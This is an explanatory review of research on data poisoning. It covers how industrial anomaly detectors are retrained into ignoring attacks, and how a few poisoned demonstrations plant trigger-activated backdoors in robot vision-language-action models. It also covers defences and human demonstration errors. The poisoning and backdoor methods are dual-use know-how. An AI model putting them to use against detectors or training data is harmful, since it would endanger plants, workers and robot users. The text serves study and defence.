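The second study, by Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, found the opposite result on the same plant. Stepwise poisoning hid six of seven attacks whether the detector examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 readings at a time, and hid the seventh only when the detector examined two. It succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and number of readings, while the gradient method succeeded in 20.

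| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, on tank levels, pressure and flow | Seven, on tank levels |
| Source of the false readings | Recorded attacks | Attacks re-created on normal recordings |
| Size | Up to 22.6 where normal readings run from 0 to 1 | Shifts of 0.83 to 1.0 where normal readings span 1.0 |
| Signals in the detector | Two, or four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
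| Readings per sequence | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Threshold | 0.2, with 0.1 for one attack | 0.2, with 0.1 for three attacks |
| Attacks hidden | None at full size, reduced versions of four | All seven in at least one setting |

### Why the results differ

The second paper does not cite the first, so the explanation has to come from comparing their designs. The number of signals cannot explain the difference, because both studies used the same four signals, the same threshold and sequences of two readings for two attacks on the first tank. The first study failed to hide these attacks even at a size of 0.25, while the second hid them at a size of 1.0.

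These sizes are not comparable, however, because Kravchik and Shabtai approximated size by how far a reading went outside the normal range, while the second study measured how far it was from the true reading. If the true level were at the top of the normal range and the false reading at the bottom, the size would be 0 by the first measure and 1.0 by the second.

Most of the recorded attacks went far outside the normal range. In one, a level sensor reported 1.814, when its normal maximum was 1. In tests on artificial wave signals, both studies found such attacks harder to hide. In the second study, false values within the normal range could differ from the true ones by up to 0.9, but false values above the range could exceed it by only 0.3 to 0.5. The detector's output could not exceed the range by more than 0.5. The second study left out the pressure and flow attacks, which included the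 most extreme values.

The other signals also differed between the two studies. The recorded attacks include the plant's reaction to the false readings, but not the true water level, so Kravchik and Shabtai had to start from the attack and work back to readings that the detector would accept. In the second study, the researchers altered the level in a stretch of normal data, so they knew the true level, and the detector had already learned all the other signals. A real attacker who controlled the sensor would also know the true level, but a real plant would react to the false readings, so its other signals would not stay normal.

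The first study's general conclusion was too optimistic because it was based largely on extreme attacks. An attacker who wants a tank to overflow may only need a false reading low enough to keep the inlet open. But both studies used only stored data, so the second did not show that the original attacks could have stayed hidden or that the re-created ones would have made a tank overflow.

Even successful poisoning could take a long time. On the wave signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. On the plant data, the stepwise method needed between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences, and longer sequences usually required more.

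### A simulated plant that reacts

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the second study to a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 feedback controllers. In such a plant, false readings alter the process as well as the training data. In one attack, a flow sensor reported too much liquid leaving a vessel, so a controller partly closed the valve and liquid built up behind it. When the false readings stopped, the valve opened, and the rush of liquid overfilled the next vessel and shut down the plant.

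Poisoning worked in all four attacks, using 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. Without poisoning, the attacks set off between 73 and 349 alerts. With poisoning, three set off none, and the fourth set off 7, all just before the shutdown and too late to help.

The attacker needed much more preparation than when poisoning stored data, because the poison disturbed the plant and could cause an early shutdown. The researchers therefore trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict shutdowns, using data from many simulated disturbances. They used only the stepwise method because the gradient method was too unpredictable. To attack a real plant, an attacker would need an accurate simulator or would have to risk many conspicuous experiments.

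The 2022 study also tested attackers who knew less about the detector. On artificial signals, the researchers designed poison for an autoencoder and used it against a convolutional network. The poison failed in all 70 settings, although it reduced the residual by a similar amount. When the detector was still an autoencoder but was trained with a different algorithm, 13 of 32 previously successful poisonings worked with one alternative algorithm and 9 with another. Keeping the detector's design secret would therefore help, but a somewhat stronger poison might still succeed.

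### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a lower threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps. On the SWaT data, Kravchik and colleagues could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. In a plant with more natural variation, the same threshold might trigger false alarms constantly.

Longer sequences also help, because the false readings have to fit a longer stretch of the plant's history. But they slightly reduce the detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are real. Across all the SWaT attacks, F1 fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40.

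A third defence runs two detectors side by side, one using short sequences and the other long ones, and lets either raise the alarm. For an attack of size 0.5 on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences against the short-sequence detector alone, 5 against the long-sequence detector alone and 62 against both together. The plant has to run and retrain two models, and may get false alarms from either.

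A detector cannot catch changes that stay below its threshold. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) shows the same problem with drift in simulated robots, although it does not study poisoning or retraining. It reports that the robots' detectors never caught sufficiently weak drift. With somewhat stronger drift, the one-legged Hopper fell after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

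An operator can also keep part of the detector fixed. In *Robust Industrial Cyber-Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings*, Kamoona, Koushkbaghi and colleagues (2026) do this for a power-grid detector that learns from labelled examples of different attacks. They train a neural network once on verified clean data, then freeze it. Later retraining changes only a simpler classifier that uses the network's output.

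They tested it against an attacker who mislabels some examples of one kind of attack, so that the retrained detector stops recognising it. They cite earlier work by Paphitis and colleagues, in which false labels on 10% to 20% of these examples seriously weakened detection of that attack but hardly changed overall accuracy. If an attack makes up 2% of the records, for example, a detector can miss it every time and still be 98% accurate.

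With the frozen network, 10% false labels reduced the average F1 across classes by only 0.9%. Detection of the chosen attack collapsed when 70% of its labels were false, a modest gain over the 60% at which it collapsed in ordinary classifiers. The frozen part also cannot adapt as the grid changes. The test falsified only labels, so it does not show whether the design would resist gradual false readings from a sensor.

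If an operator later discovers poisoned records, they need to retrain the detector without them. This takes less computation if the operator has trained several models on separate parts of the data, because only the models that used the poisoned part need retraining.

### Contaminated training data in plants and grids

Human error can also put attack data into a detector's training set all at once. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, point out that someone may merge the wrong files or forget to label an attack period. They mixed SWaT attack records into the supposedly normal training data of 11 detectors. An autoencoder that processes sequences had the best F1 score, 0.881, when trained on clean data. Adding randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the normal data reduced its score to 0.440.

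Detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data also failed badly, and one detector's score fell from 0.848 to 0.335. A few attack records in the training set are enough to give later attacks a close neighbour that counts as normal. Principal component analysis, which summarises all the data in a few overall patterns, never lost more than 0.045 from its clean score of 0.813. An operator who compared only clean scores would have chosen one of the detectors that poisoning harms more.

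The experiment may exaggerate the damage, because an injected record could come from the same attack as a test record, only moments apart. But the researchers also set each alarm threshold with correctly labelled data, which a plant with contaminated records might not have, and this could make the damage look smaller. When they instead added zero-mean noise to up to 10% of the normal records, performance barely changed, though they tried only one noise level.

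Other recent work studies the poisoning of learned systems that help run power grids. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, study neural networks that calculate how to meet electricity demand at low cost within the grid's limits. They compare how well networks with three different ways of handling those limits withstand poisoned training data. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes forecasting software produce false forecasts, which disrupt a local distribution grid. In both cases the poisoned model influences how operators run the grid, so it can do harm even if no separate attack gets past a detector.

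None of these studies reports an attacker poisoning the detector of a real plant or grid through retraining. The experiments used stored recordings, artificial signals and simulations. Kravchik and colleagues compare the stealth of their simulated attacks with that of Stuxnet, the malware that targeted nuclear centrifuges in Iran, but Stuxnet did not work by retraining a detector. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none has happened, because successful poisoning raises no alarm. An operator would need to have kept the old training data and earlier versions of the detector to find it afterwards.

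## Robot arms trained on a few poisoned demonstrations

A robot arm often learns from recordings that strangers made and posted online. An attacker can therefore put false examples straight into its training data, whereas poisoning the water plant's detector required small changes to live sensor readings. In experiments on real arms in 2026, a handful of false examples was enough to create a backdoor that made the arm fail or perform a different action when the trigger appeared.

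### From a shared collection to one robot's task

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network that already handles pictures and text and training it on robot demonstrations by behaviour cloning. A user can then fine-tune the model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations of that job. The fine-tuning sets in the experiments below ranged from about 50 demonstrations to a few hundred.

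Volunteers supply much of the data for cheap arms. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a small model for such arms, trained on 481 datasets from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoAct2*, used 1,222 public datasets from 377 users, with a total of 38,059 demonstrations. They removed files with missing or corrupt values, as well as datasets that were made for testing, had unsuitable licences or received low quality scores. They do not describe any of these filters as a check for poisoning. The quality score came from three demonstrations per dataset, and the average dataset held about 31. If the three were chosen at random, they would include the one bad demonstration in a dataset of that size about one time in ten.

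### Why a rare cue is enough

A simplified policy shows why a few examples can go a long way. Suppose its movement is

u = f(x) + wc,

where f(x) is the normal response to the scene x, and c is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Training adjusts both f and the weight w. In every honest demonstration c = 0, so w has no effect on the movement and honest data do not pull it in any direction. If every poisoned demonstration shifts the movement by the same amount s, training eventually reaches w = s, whether there are three such demonstrations or three hundred. Without the cue, the robot still moves by f(x).

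Unlike in the earlier example of the odd lid, no honest record contradicts the false ones, so the attacker has nothing to outvote.

The false movements have to agree with one another for the robot to learn a particular response. If the shifts are random and average zero, w settles near zero. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, compared random and consistent false movements on SmolVLA in five tasks. With random movements, the robot failed 71% of the time on average when the trigger was present and succeeded 75% of the time without it. Movements that followed a consistent rule raised these figures to 90% and 91%.

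A real network has no separate weight for each cue. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied attention, which measures how strongly each part of a picture influences the network's result. In the early layers of backdoored models, attention was much the same with and without the trigger. In the deeper layers, it moved from the objects of the task to the trigger. This helps explain why normal behaviour survives, since most of the processing is unchanged until the trigger appears.

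The separation is incomplete, however. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes computed from clean and poisoned demonstrations during ordinary mixed training. The two conflicted in 68% of comparisons, meaning that a step towards one goal was partly a step away from the other. Poisoning can therefore reduce a model's normal skill. In a physical test in *TrustVLA*, by Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), an unpoisoned model completed a strawberry-moving task in 26 of 30 attempts, while a poisoned one managed only 17 with no trigger present.

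### Four experiments on real arms

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) used an SO-101, a low-cost arm with six joints, to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The trigger was an invented word in the written instruction, and the poisoned demonstrations paired that word with one fixed arm position. Huang and colleagues used an extra blue cup as the trigger, aiming to make the robot put that cup on a white plate instead of doing its task.

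In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial arms that sorted screws and collected parts from a table. The trigger was an everyday workshop object near the edge of the scene, meant to make the arm drop what it was lifting. They used a smaller camera-based policy rather than a vision-language-action model. Guo and colleagues used the starting position of the arm's joints as the trigger, so they didn't need to add an object or word.

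| Study | Robot | Clean and poisoned demonstrations | Trigger | Normal success | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101 | 320 and 0 | Word | About 50% | 27.8% success |
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101 | 320 and 1 | Word | About 50% | 6.7% success |
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101 | 320 and 3 | Word | About 50% | 0% success |
| Huang and colleagues | PiPER | 200 and 2 for each of four tasks | Extra cup | 48 of 80 | Task failed in 72 of 80, attacker's goal reached in 46 |
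| Zhang and colleagues | FANUC and xArm 6 | About 45 and 5 | Workshop object | 37 of 40 | Attacker's behaviour in 36 of 40 |
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101 | About 90 and 10 for each of five tasks | Starting position | 79% to 97% | Task failed in 90% to 98% |

Even with no poisoned demonstrations, including the word in the instruction lowered SmolVLA's success rate from about 50% to 27.8% (25 of 90 trials), because the instruction was unfamiliar. The effect of one poisoned demonstration is therefore the further drop to 6.7%. Bühler and Schutera trained one model for each number of poisoned demonstrations, so some of that further drop may be ordinary variation between training runs.

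The arm failed in different ways after training with one poisoned demonstration and with three. With one, the model still predicted joint movements on stored recordings about as accurately as before, even when the instruction contained the trigger word. But the arm itself moved plausibly but too imprecisely to place the brick. With three, it went to the attacker's fixed position. The trigger word also worked in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned demonstrations always had it at the front.

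The count of 72 disrupted trials on the PiPER arm needs a similar correction, because the poisoned robot also failed in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger. The trigger, a cup, therefore raised the number of failures by 40. An extra object might also distract an unpoisoned robot, but the physical trials did not test this. In simulation, the trigger object had little effect on an unpoisoned model of the same type, which failed in only 5.9% of trials with the object present.

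Guo and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model fails from the same unusual starting position, so the 90% to 98% may include failures that the position would have caused anyway.

### Stopping a robot and steering it

Making a robot arm perform a task of the attacker's choosing is harder than making it fail, because every stage of the chosen task has to succeed. An attacker who only wants to stop the robot needs just one error, such as the arm freezing, missing the brick or dropping it. Huang and colleagues divide their target task into five stages: approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it, and leaving it stable in the right place. If each stage worked 90% of the time, the whole sequence would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

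In 500 simulated trials with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, two earlier attacks almost always brought the arm to the attacker's object. One then failed between lifting and releasing the object in about half of all trials, and the other failed between release and stable placement in 45%. Small errors had probably carried the arm into positions that none of the poisoned demonstrations covered, where the policy followed what it had learned from the far more numerous clean ones.

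The difficulty of teaching an arm the attacker's behavior seems to depend more on the length of the action sequence than on whether the attacker chose it. Three poisoned demonstrations taught SmolVLA to move to a fixed position, and five were enough for the industrial arms to drop parts in most triggered trials. The attacker chose both actions, but the fixed position never changes and dropping a part takes only a moment. The PiPER arm had to carry out a complete pick-and-place task, and it did so in just over half of triggered trials.

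Even that result depended on the attacker in Huang and colleagues' study controlling the training process as well as poisoning data. This control let the attacker stop updates from clean demonstrations from overwriting what the model had learned from the poisoned ones. Across four models in simulation, their method reached the attacker's goal in 78.2% of trials. With ordinary training on the same share of poisoned data, the better of two earlier attacks reached it in 15.5%. Someone who can only upload demonstrations to a public collection is closer to the second situation.

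*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on another arm, a Franka, with 4% of the demonstrations poisoned. The arm performed the attacker's task in 50% of trials when a cube in the scene was combined with a special phrase, and its normal success rate was 60%. The same attack reached 48% on that model in simulation. But an attack meant to open the gripper worked in only 20% of physical trials, after reaching 94% in simulation with a different visual trigger. High success in simulation is therefore a poor guide to what a backdoor will do on a real arm.

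### How far the results carry

All four experiments tested a few known tasks in a laboratory, some of them in very few trials. Zhang and colleagues ran ten trials for each combination of robot, task and condition, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Where a robot normally succeeds only 50% or 60% of the time, a user may mistake a triggered failure for an ordinary one, which makes the attack harder to notice. But a robot that fails so often is unlikely to be doing important work unsupervised.

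The attacker needs a way to present the trigger as well as alter the data. Someone has to type the word, put the cup on the table, or set the arm's joints. Guo and colleagues suppose that a maintenance technician sets the joints during calibration. A technician with that access could also damage the robot directly, though a backdoor would be harder to trace. The workshop objects that Zhang and colleagues use as triggers are more worrying because they could appear in the scene without the attacker's help.

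It is also unclear whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations or a fixed share. The simplified policy above suggests a fixed number, since honest data never change w. Bühler and Schutera cite a result for language models in which 250 poisoned samples worked across a wide range of model sizes. If robots need a fixed share instead, such as 1%, that would be about 230 of the 22,900 demonstrations in SmolVLA's shared collection. None of these studies tested poisoning at that scale. Experiments that varied the share, such as those of Li, Zhao and colleagues, do not settle the question because they kept the dataset the same size.

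Bühler and Schutera also poisoned the last stage of training, on one task, whereas poison in a shared collection would have to survive the user's own fine-tuning. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning if an attacker builds them directly into selected weights of a base model. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), such a backdoor still worked in 79.8% of real-world trials after clean fine-tuning. An attacker who uploads a demonstration has much less control than one who edits the weights.

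These studies show that the attack works under favourable conditions and requires few resources to attempt. None of them reports a poisoned dataset in a real public collection.

### Defences on the finished robot

A backdoored robot passes ordinary acceptance tests unless a test happens to include the trigger. Retraining on clean demonstrations can also leave the backdoor in place, because they do not contain the trigger and so nothing in them contradicts the false response. In simulation, Huang and colleagues' attack reached its goal in 86.4% of trials before retraining and 73.4% after 5,000 further training steps, while the robot's normal success rate fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. On an industrial arm, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack still worked in three or four of five trials after retraining.

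Industrial arms commonly stop when a joint moves too far or a force grows too large. An arm can stay within these limits and still drop a part, put it in the wrong box or insert a battery backwards, because these are normal movements at the wrong time or place.

Other defences alter what the robot sees or reads, and each works only on the kind of trigger it was built for. Compressing or blurring the camera images only reduced the success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack to between 73% and 75%, because a cup is still recognisable in a poor picture. Compression had little effect on the starting-position backdoor, which does not depend on the picture. Guo and colleagues also tested removing part of the network and directing attention to meaningful objects, but neither stopped the attack.

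Defenses applied to the instruction did no better against the steering attack in *AttackVLA*. A language model that screened instructions for suspicious wording lowered the attack's success rate in simulation from 75% to 55%. Adding a protective sentence before every instruction stopped the attack completely but also reduced success on normal tasks to zero.

The best results came from Fu and colleagues' software, which searches each camera picture for the trigger. It monitors values inside the network that shift when a trigger is present, then looks for a small region of the picture whose removal returns those values to normal, and paints over it. On a real arm, a purple block used as the trigger had cut success to 1 of 30 trials in each of two tasks. With the defence, the arm succeeded in 15 trials of one task and 24 of the other, compared with 17 and 28 for the same poisoned model without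 the trigger. In simulation, the software caught more than 99% of triggered trials and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones.

This method needs access to the network's internal values and a few clean recordings from the robot's own workplace. It works only against small visual triggers, so it would not catch a trigger that is a word or a starting position. Fu and colleagues do not claim that it resists an attacker who designs a trigger to evade it.

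Zhang and colleagues used a similar defence on the screw-sorting task, erasing suspicious regions outside the robot's working area. They report that the robot completed the task in all five triggered trials, but also that the attack succeeded in one of the five, without explaining how both can be true. Running on a small onboard computer, the defence slowed the robot only slightly, from 32 cycles in ten minutes to 29. It would miss a trigger on the part itself, because it leaves the working area untouched.

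### Checking the data before training

Screening the demonstrations would avoid the need to recognise a trigger later. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the origin, or provenance, of every demonstration. If that record survives when developers merge and relabel datasets, they can remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be untrustworthy, although the record cannot show that a demonstration is free of poison. The survey adds that checks must cover whole sequences, because each picture and movement may look normal when the poison lies in how they follow one another.

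Statistical screening works well against attacks that aren't designed to evade it. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that one standard method flagged 96% to 98% of ordinary attacks but only 1% to 18% of attacks with more selective triggers.

Comparing each instruction with its recording may be more promising. In the poisoned PiPER demonstrations, the robot performed a different task from the one in the instruction. In the poisoned SmolVLA demonstrations, the instruction was to place a brick on a square, but the arm went to a fixed position. A careful reviewer could notice either mismatch.

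SmolVLA and MolmoAct2 may already have removed some mismatches by accident. Volunteers often leave labels such as "Test run", so both teams had a model write new instructions. Fang and colleagues' model was given sample pictures from each demonstration along with the old instruction. If it correctly described a poisoned recording as a robot putting a cup on a plate, the recording would become a correctly labelled demonstration of that task. A new description might also leave out an invented trigger word. Neither team tested whether rewriting removes poison, and a model that relied too much on the old instruction could preserve it.

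Relabelling would be less effective against attacks that make the robot drop parts. In those demonstrations, the robot starts the task named in the instruction but lets go too early. If the trigger is a starting position, there is also no odd word or object to notice. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the person steering the arm had fumbled.

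## Human mistakes in robot demonstrations

People make mistakes when they steer robots, and a policy trained on their recordings learns the mistakes along with the task. These mistakes are easy to miss because a demonstration can contain several and still end in success.

### How mistakes get into a recording

*LocoManiLab* (2026), which presents a test system for humanoid robots, describes a common way to record demonstrations. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves two hand controllers, and the robot follows. A computer records the commands, the robot's measured state and its camera view. In simulation, software ends the recording once the robot has completed the task. On the real robot, the operator decides when to stop, and stopping too early leaves the end of the task out of the demonstration.

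The equipment causes some of the mistakes. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of recordings. It reports that when the video lags behind the robot, the operator notices an overshoot late, waits for the picture to catch up, and then steers back. In a simulated test with a 2 cm target, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds doubled the average time to reach it, from about 13 to 26 seconds. Operators also pause when they have to keep switching one controller between the arms, waist and wheels.

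Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) report in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* that demonstrations by inexperienced operators contain tremor, abrupt adjustments and repeated attempts. An operator can also move smoothly but make a mistake at a decisive moment, such as opening the gripper while the robot is carrying something.

Sometimes the operator acts correctly, but on information that the robot lacks. In one test by the Maniformer team, operators standing in the room could see a block outside the robot's view and reached for it with the nearer arm. A policy trained on these recordings chose the correct arm only half the time, no better than chance. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes the more general problem that demonstrations that are consistent from the operator's viewpoint can look inconsistent from the policy's.

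### Why the policy copies mistakes

In its simplest form, behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

(1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²,

where sᵢ and aᵢ are the observation and the operator's action at step i of N. If the same situation occurs in many demonstrations, the policy with the lowest loss responds with the average of the recorded actions.

Suppose a command of +1 closes the gripper and −1 opens it, and the gripper stays closed for any value above zero. If 40 of 100 demonstrations wrongly open it at the same point, a policy that learns the average command outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 there, and the robot holds on. If 80 do, the average is −0.6 and the robot drops the object. Tremor does less harm because it pushes the arm left as often as right, so the average stays close to the intended movement. Some policies instead learn a probability for each action, and such a policy would drop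 the object in about 40% of attempts with 40 wrong demonstrations and about 80% with 80.

Averaging helps only with errors in the actions. The Maniformer team added false offsets to the joint angles in recordings of a robot passing a test tube from one hand to the other and inserting it into a rack. The offsets averaged zero across the dataset, but each stayed constant throughout a recording. The resulting policy succeeded in 20% of 30 real trials, compared with 63.3% for a policy trained on correct angles. These errors in the policy's input did not cancel, just as the noise in the starting state did not cancel in the scalar example.

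The team also measured how much of an operator's clumsiness a real robot copies. They trained a two-armed robot to move blocks using 100 demonstrations, and replaced up to 80 of these with recordings that contained pauses and detours. With 80 replaced, the average path in the demonstrations was 21.5 cm longer than in the clean set, and the robot's path grew by 19.4 cm, or 90% as much. The robot copied only 45% of the extra jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. It still completed the task, but took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3. The experiment covered only one task and one type of policy.

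### How small deviations grow

The policy also makes small errors of its own, which can build up in a closed loop. Suppose every step adds a new error ε to the arm's position, while the loop multiplies the existing deviation e by a factor g:

e(k+1) = g·e(k) + ε.

Close to the demonstrated path, the policy has usually learned to steer back, so g, the factor by which each step multiplies the existing deviation, is below 1. With g = 0.5 and a new error of 1 mm per step, the deviation never exceeds 2 mm. Farther out, the policy has no examples to copy and may steer the wrong way, which raises g above 1. With g = 1.1, the same errors produce a deviation of about 16 cm after 30 steps.

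Mistakes do disproportionate harm in longer tasks. If a policy leaves the familiar path once in 10,000 steps and never returns, it spends an average of about 4.5 steps off the path in a 300-step task and about 18 in a 600-step task. Doubling the length quadruples the number of steps off the path, because the policy has twice as many chances to leave it and, on average, twice as many steps remaining when it does. A policy that recovered immediately would average only 0.03 steps off the path in the shorter task and 0.06 in the longer one.

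The harm also depends on when the error occurs. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure this by training a second program to make a finished policy fail. The program may add only a small disturbance δ to each action. They define how critical a state s is as

C(s) = max Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a),

where a is the demonstrator's action, Q is a learned score that rises with the risk of failure, and the maximum covers all permitted disturbances. In a simulated hammering task, the value peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. Little seems to happen at that moment, but a slight misalignment can make the hammer fall later. An error of the same size earlier in the approach is easy to correct.

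Ciftci and colleagues improved results on a real robot arm by giving critical states more weight in training. Success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 attempts for each figure. They study small errors in carrying out an action, not mistakes by demonstrators, but the same sensitivity to error in critical states helps explain why one badly timed release can do more harm than a long tremor. Their weighting also relies on the demonstrator having acted well in those states. If the demonstrator opened the gripper too early in one of them, the robot would learn the mistake more strongly because of the extra weight.

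### Filtering out shaky movements and early releases

Curation means scoring training examples and discarding those judged bad. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven ways of doing this in a simple simulator where an arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. A scripted controller, rather than a person, produced correct demonstrations, and Bedi then damaged 40% of them. In one dataset, the damaged demonstrations contained shaky actions, tremor or a detour, or stopped about halfway. In another, the gripper opened while the arm was carrying the object. Each policy learned from 150 demonstrations and then made 50 attempts, and Bedi repeated the training with three random seeds.

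The shaky dataset produced a success rate of 55.3%, compared with 72.0% for clean demonstrations. The early releases produced 36.0%, compared with 62.7% for clean demonstrations. Both clean figures come from the same kind of data, so the nine-point difference between them roughly indicates how much chance affects the results.

Bedi's explanation is that shaky movements average out, while an early release is wrong in the same way each time. This fits the loss formula, but the shaky dataset also contained detours and early stops, which do not average out. The results do not show the effect of each of the four defects separately.

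Bedi measured detection as the probability that a filter ranks a random clean demonstration above a random defective one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the filter ranks every defective demonstration above every clean one. An isolation forest, which detects unusual combinations of action statistics, scored 0.97 on the shaky dataset, and filtering with it raised success to 71.3%. A smoothness filter raised success almost as much, to 70.0%, even though its detection score was only 0.48. Both success rates varied by about ten points between seeds.

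Filters that used only the actions missed the early releases. Their detection scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.54, because opening the gripper is a normal action and only the arm's position shows that it came too soon. The most useful filter compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, the recordings most like it in both actions and positions. It scored 0.86 and raised the success rate from 36.0% to 48.0%, recovering 45% of the loss (the paper says a third). Bedi acknowledges choosing one group of defects that would show in the actions and another that would show only in the arm's path, so the action-only filters failed partly because of how the test was designed.

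### Good detection and a bad policy

In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) moved the early-release test to a simulator with more realistic contact between objects. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and in 64 of the 80 demonstrations it dropped the bowl while lifting it. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, compared with 93.3% for one trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations. Each filter kept the 60 demonstrations it rated highest. Bedi again used three seeds, with 30 attempts per seed.

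The table compares the early-release results of both studies.

| Filter | Detection, 40% defective | Success, 40% defective | Detection, 80% defective | Success, 80% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 36.0% | – | 3.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.54 | 35.3% | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Entropy (how much the actions vary) | 0.47 | 30.7% | 0.28 | 77.8% |
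| Ensemble (several measures combined) | 0.29 | 32.0% | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 48.0% | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment (similarity to the average path) | 0.76 | 37.3% | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Gripper timing | – | – | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 62.7% | – | 93.3% |

Gripper timing detected defects best, but the policy trained on the demonstrations it kept succeeded in only 13.3% of attempts. This filter scores a demonstration higher the later the gripper opens. Bedi found that it kept many defective demonstrations in which the gripper dropped the bowl later than in others, and discarded some clean ones. The detection score weights every pair of clean and defective demonstrations equally, whereas the policy depends on which 60 demonstrations remain. Bedi calls the gripper-timing policy the worst of the filtered policies, although the one from the isolation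 forest did worse, at 3.3%.

The best results are harder to explain. With only 16 clean demonstrations, any filter that keeps 60 must keep at least 44 defective ones. Even a perfect filter would therefore lower the defective share only from 80% to 73%, yet the ensemble raised success from 3.3% to 91.1%. If the policy averaged the recorded actions, it should still drop the bowl. The timing of the remaining releases may matter a lot, but Bedi does not test this. The ranking of the filters is therefore less reliable than the broader finding that a good detection score does not guarantee a good policy.

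Bedi also found that differences in recording length can inflate detection scores. Recordings in which the arm dropped the bowl ran to the limit of 500 steps, while successful ones ended after about 325. Five filters appeared to detect the defects perfectly because their scores depended on length. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the isolation forest's detection score fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

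The two studies disagree about several filters, partly because they use the same names for different methods. The entropy filter favoured varied actions in the study with 40% defective demonstrations and consistent actions in the one with 80%. The later ensemble included gripper timing, a direct sign of early release. The later versions of trajectory alignment, nearest neighbours and the isolation forest used demonstrations known to be clean as a reference, which a team with an unsorted dataset may not have. The clean reference probably helped trajectory alignment, whose earlier version compared each recording with an average that included the defective ones. The nearest-neighbour filter was the most useful in the first study but unreliable in the second, where its success rate had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across the three seeds.

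Both studies used one simulated task and defects that Bedi inserted. Bedi suggests that 20% to 40% is a more typical share of defective demonstrations in practice than 80%.

### Demonstrations from real people

Real operators differ widely too. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer simulated arms remotely. Plain behaviour cloning put a square nut on a rod in 58.7% of attempts when it learned from 100 demonstrations by the two most experienced operators, and in 22.0% when it learned from 100 by the two least experienced. Prediction error was a poor guide to how well a policy would perform. Across several tasks, the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out recordings had a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best version.

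Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore score each demonstration by its estimated effect on the robot's success. They use an influence function, which estimates how a result would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the policy. For a demonstration with loss ℓ, the influence is

−∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓ,

where J is the policy's expected result, with 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The gradients ∇J and ∇ℓ give the effect of small changes in the weights on J and ℓ, and H contains the second derivatives of the whole training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ is the direction in which the weights would move if the demonstration counted more, and multiplying by ∇J converts that movement into a change in success. To estimate it, the real robot makes 25 attempts. A demonstration gains credit if it encouraged the actions taken in successful attempts and loses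 credit if it encouraged those in failed ones.

This method raised the success rate by 38% on a real arm that learned to tie a simplified knot from demonstrations of mixed quality. In another task, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Most demonstrators slid the bin, but sliding stopped working when the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution. The method raised the success rate from zero to between 84% and 88% by favouring demonstrations in which the bin was lifted. The sliding demonstrations contained no mistakes, and filters that reward consistent movement tended to keep them.

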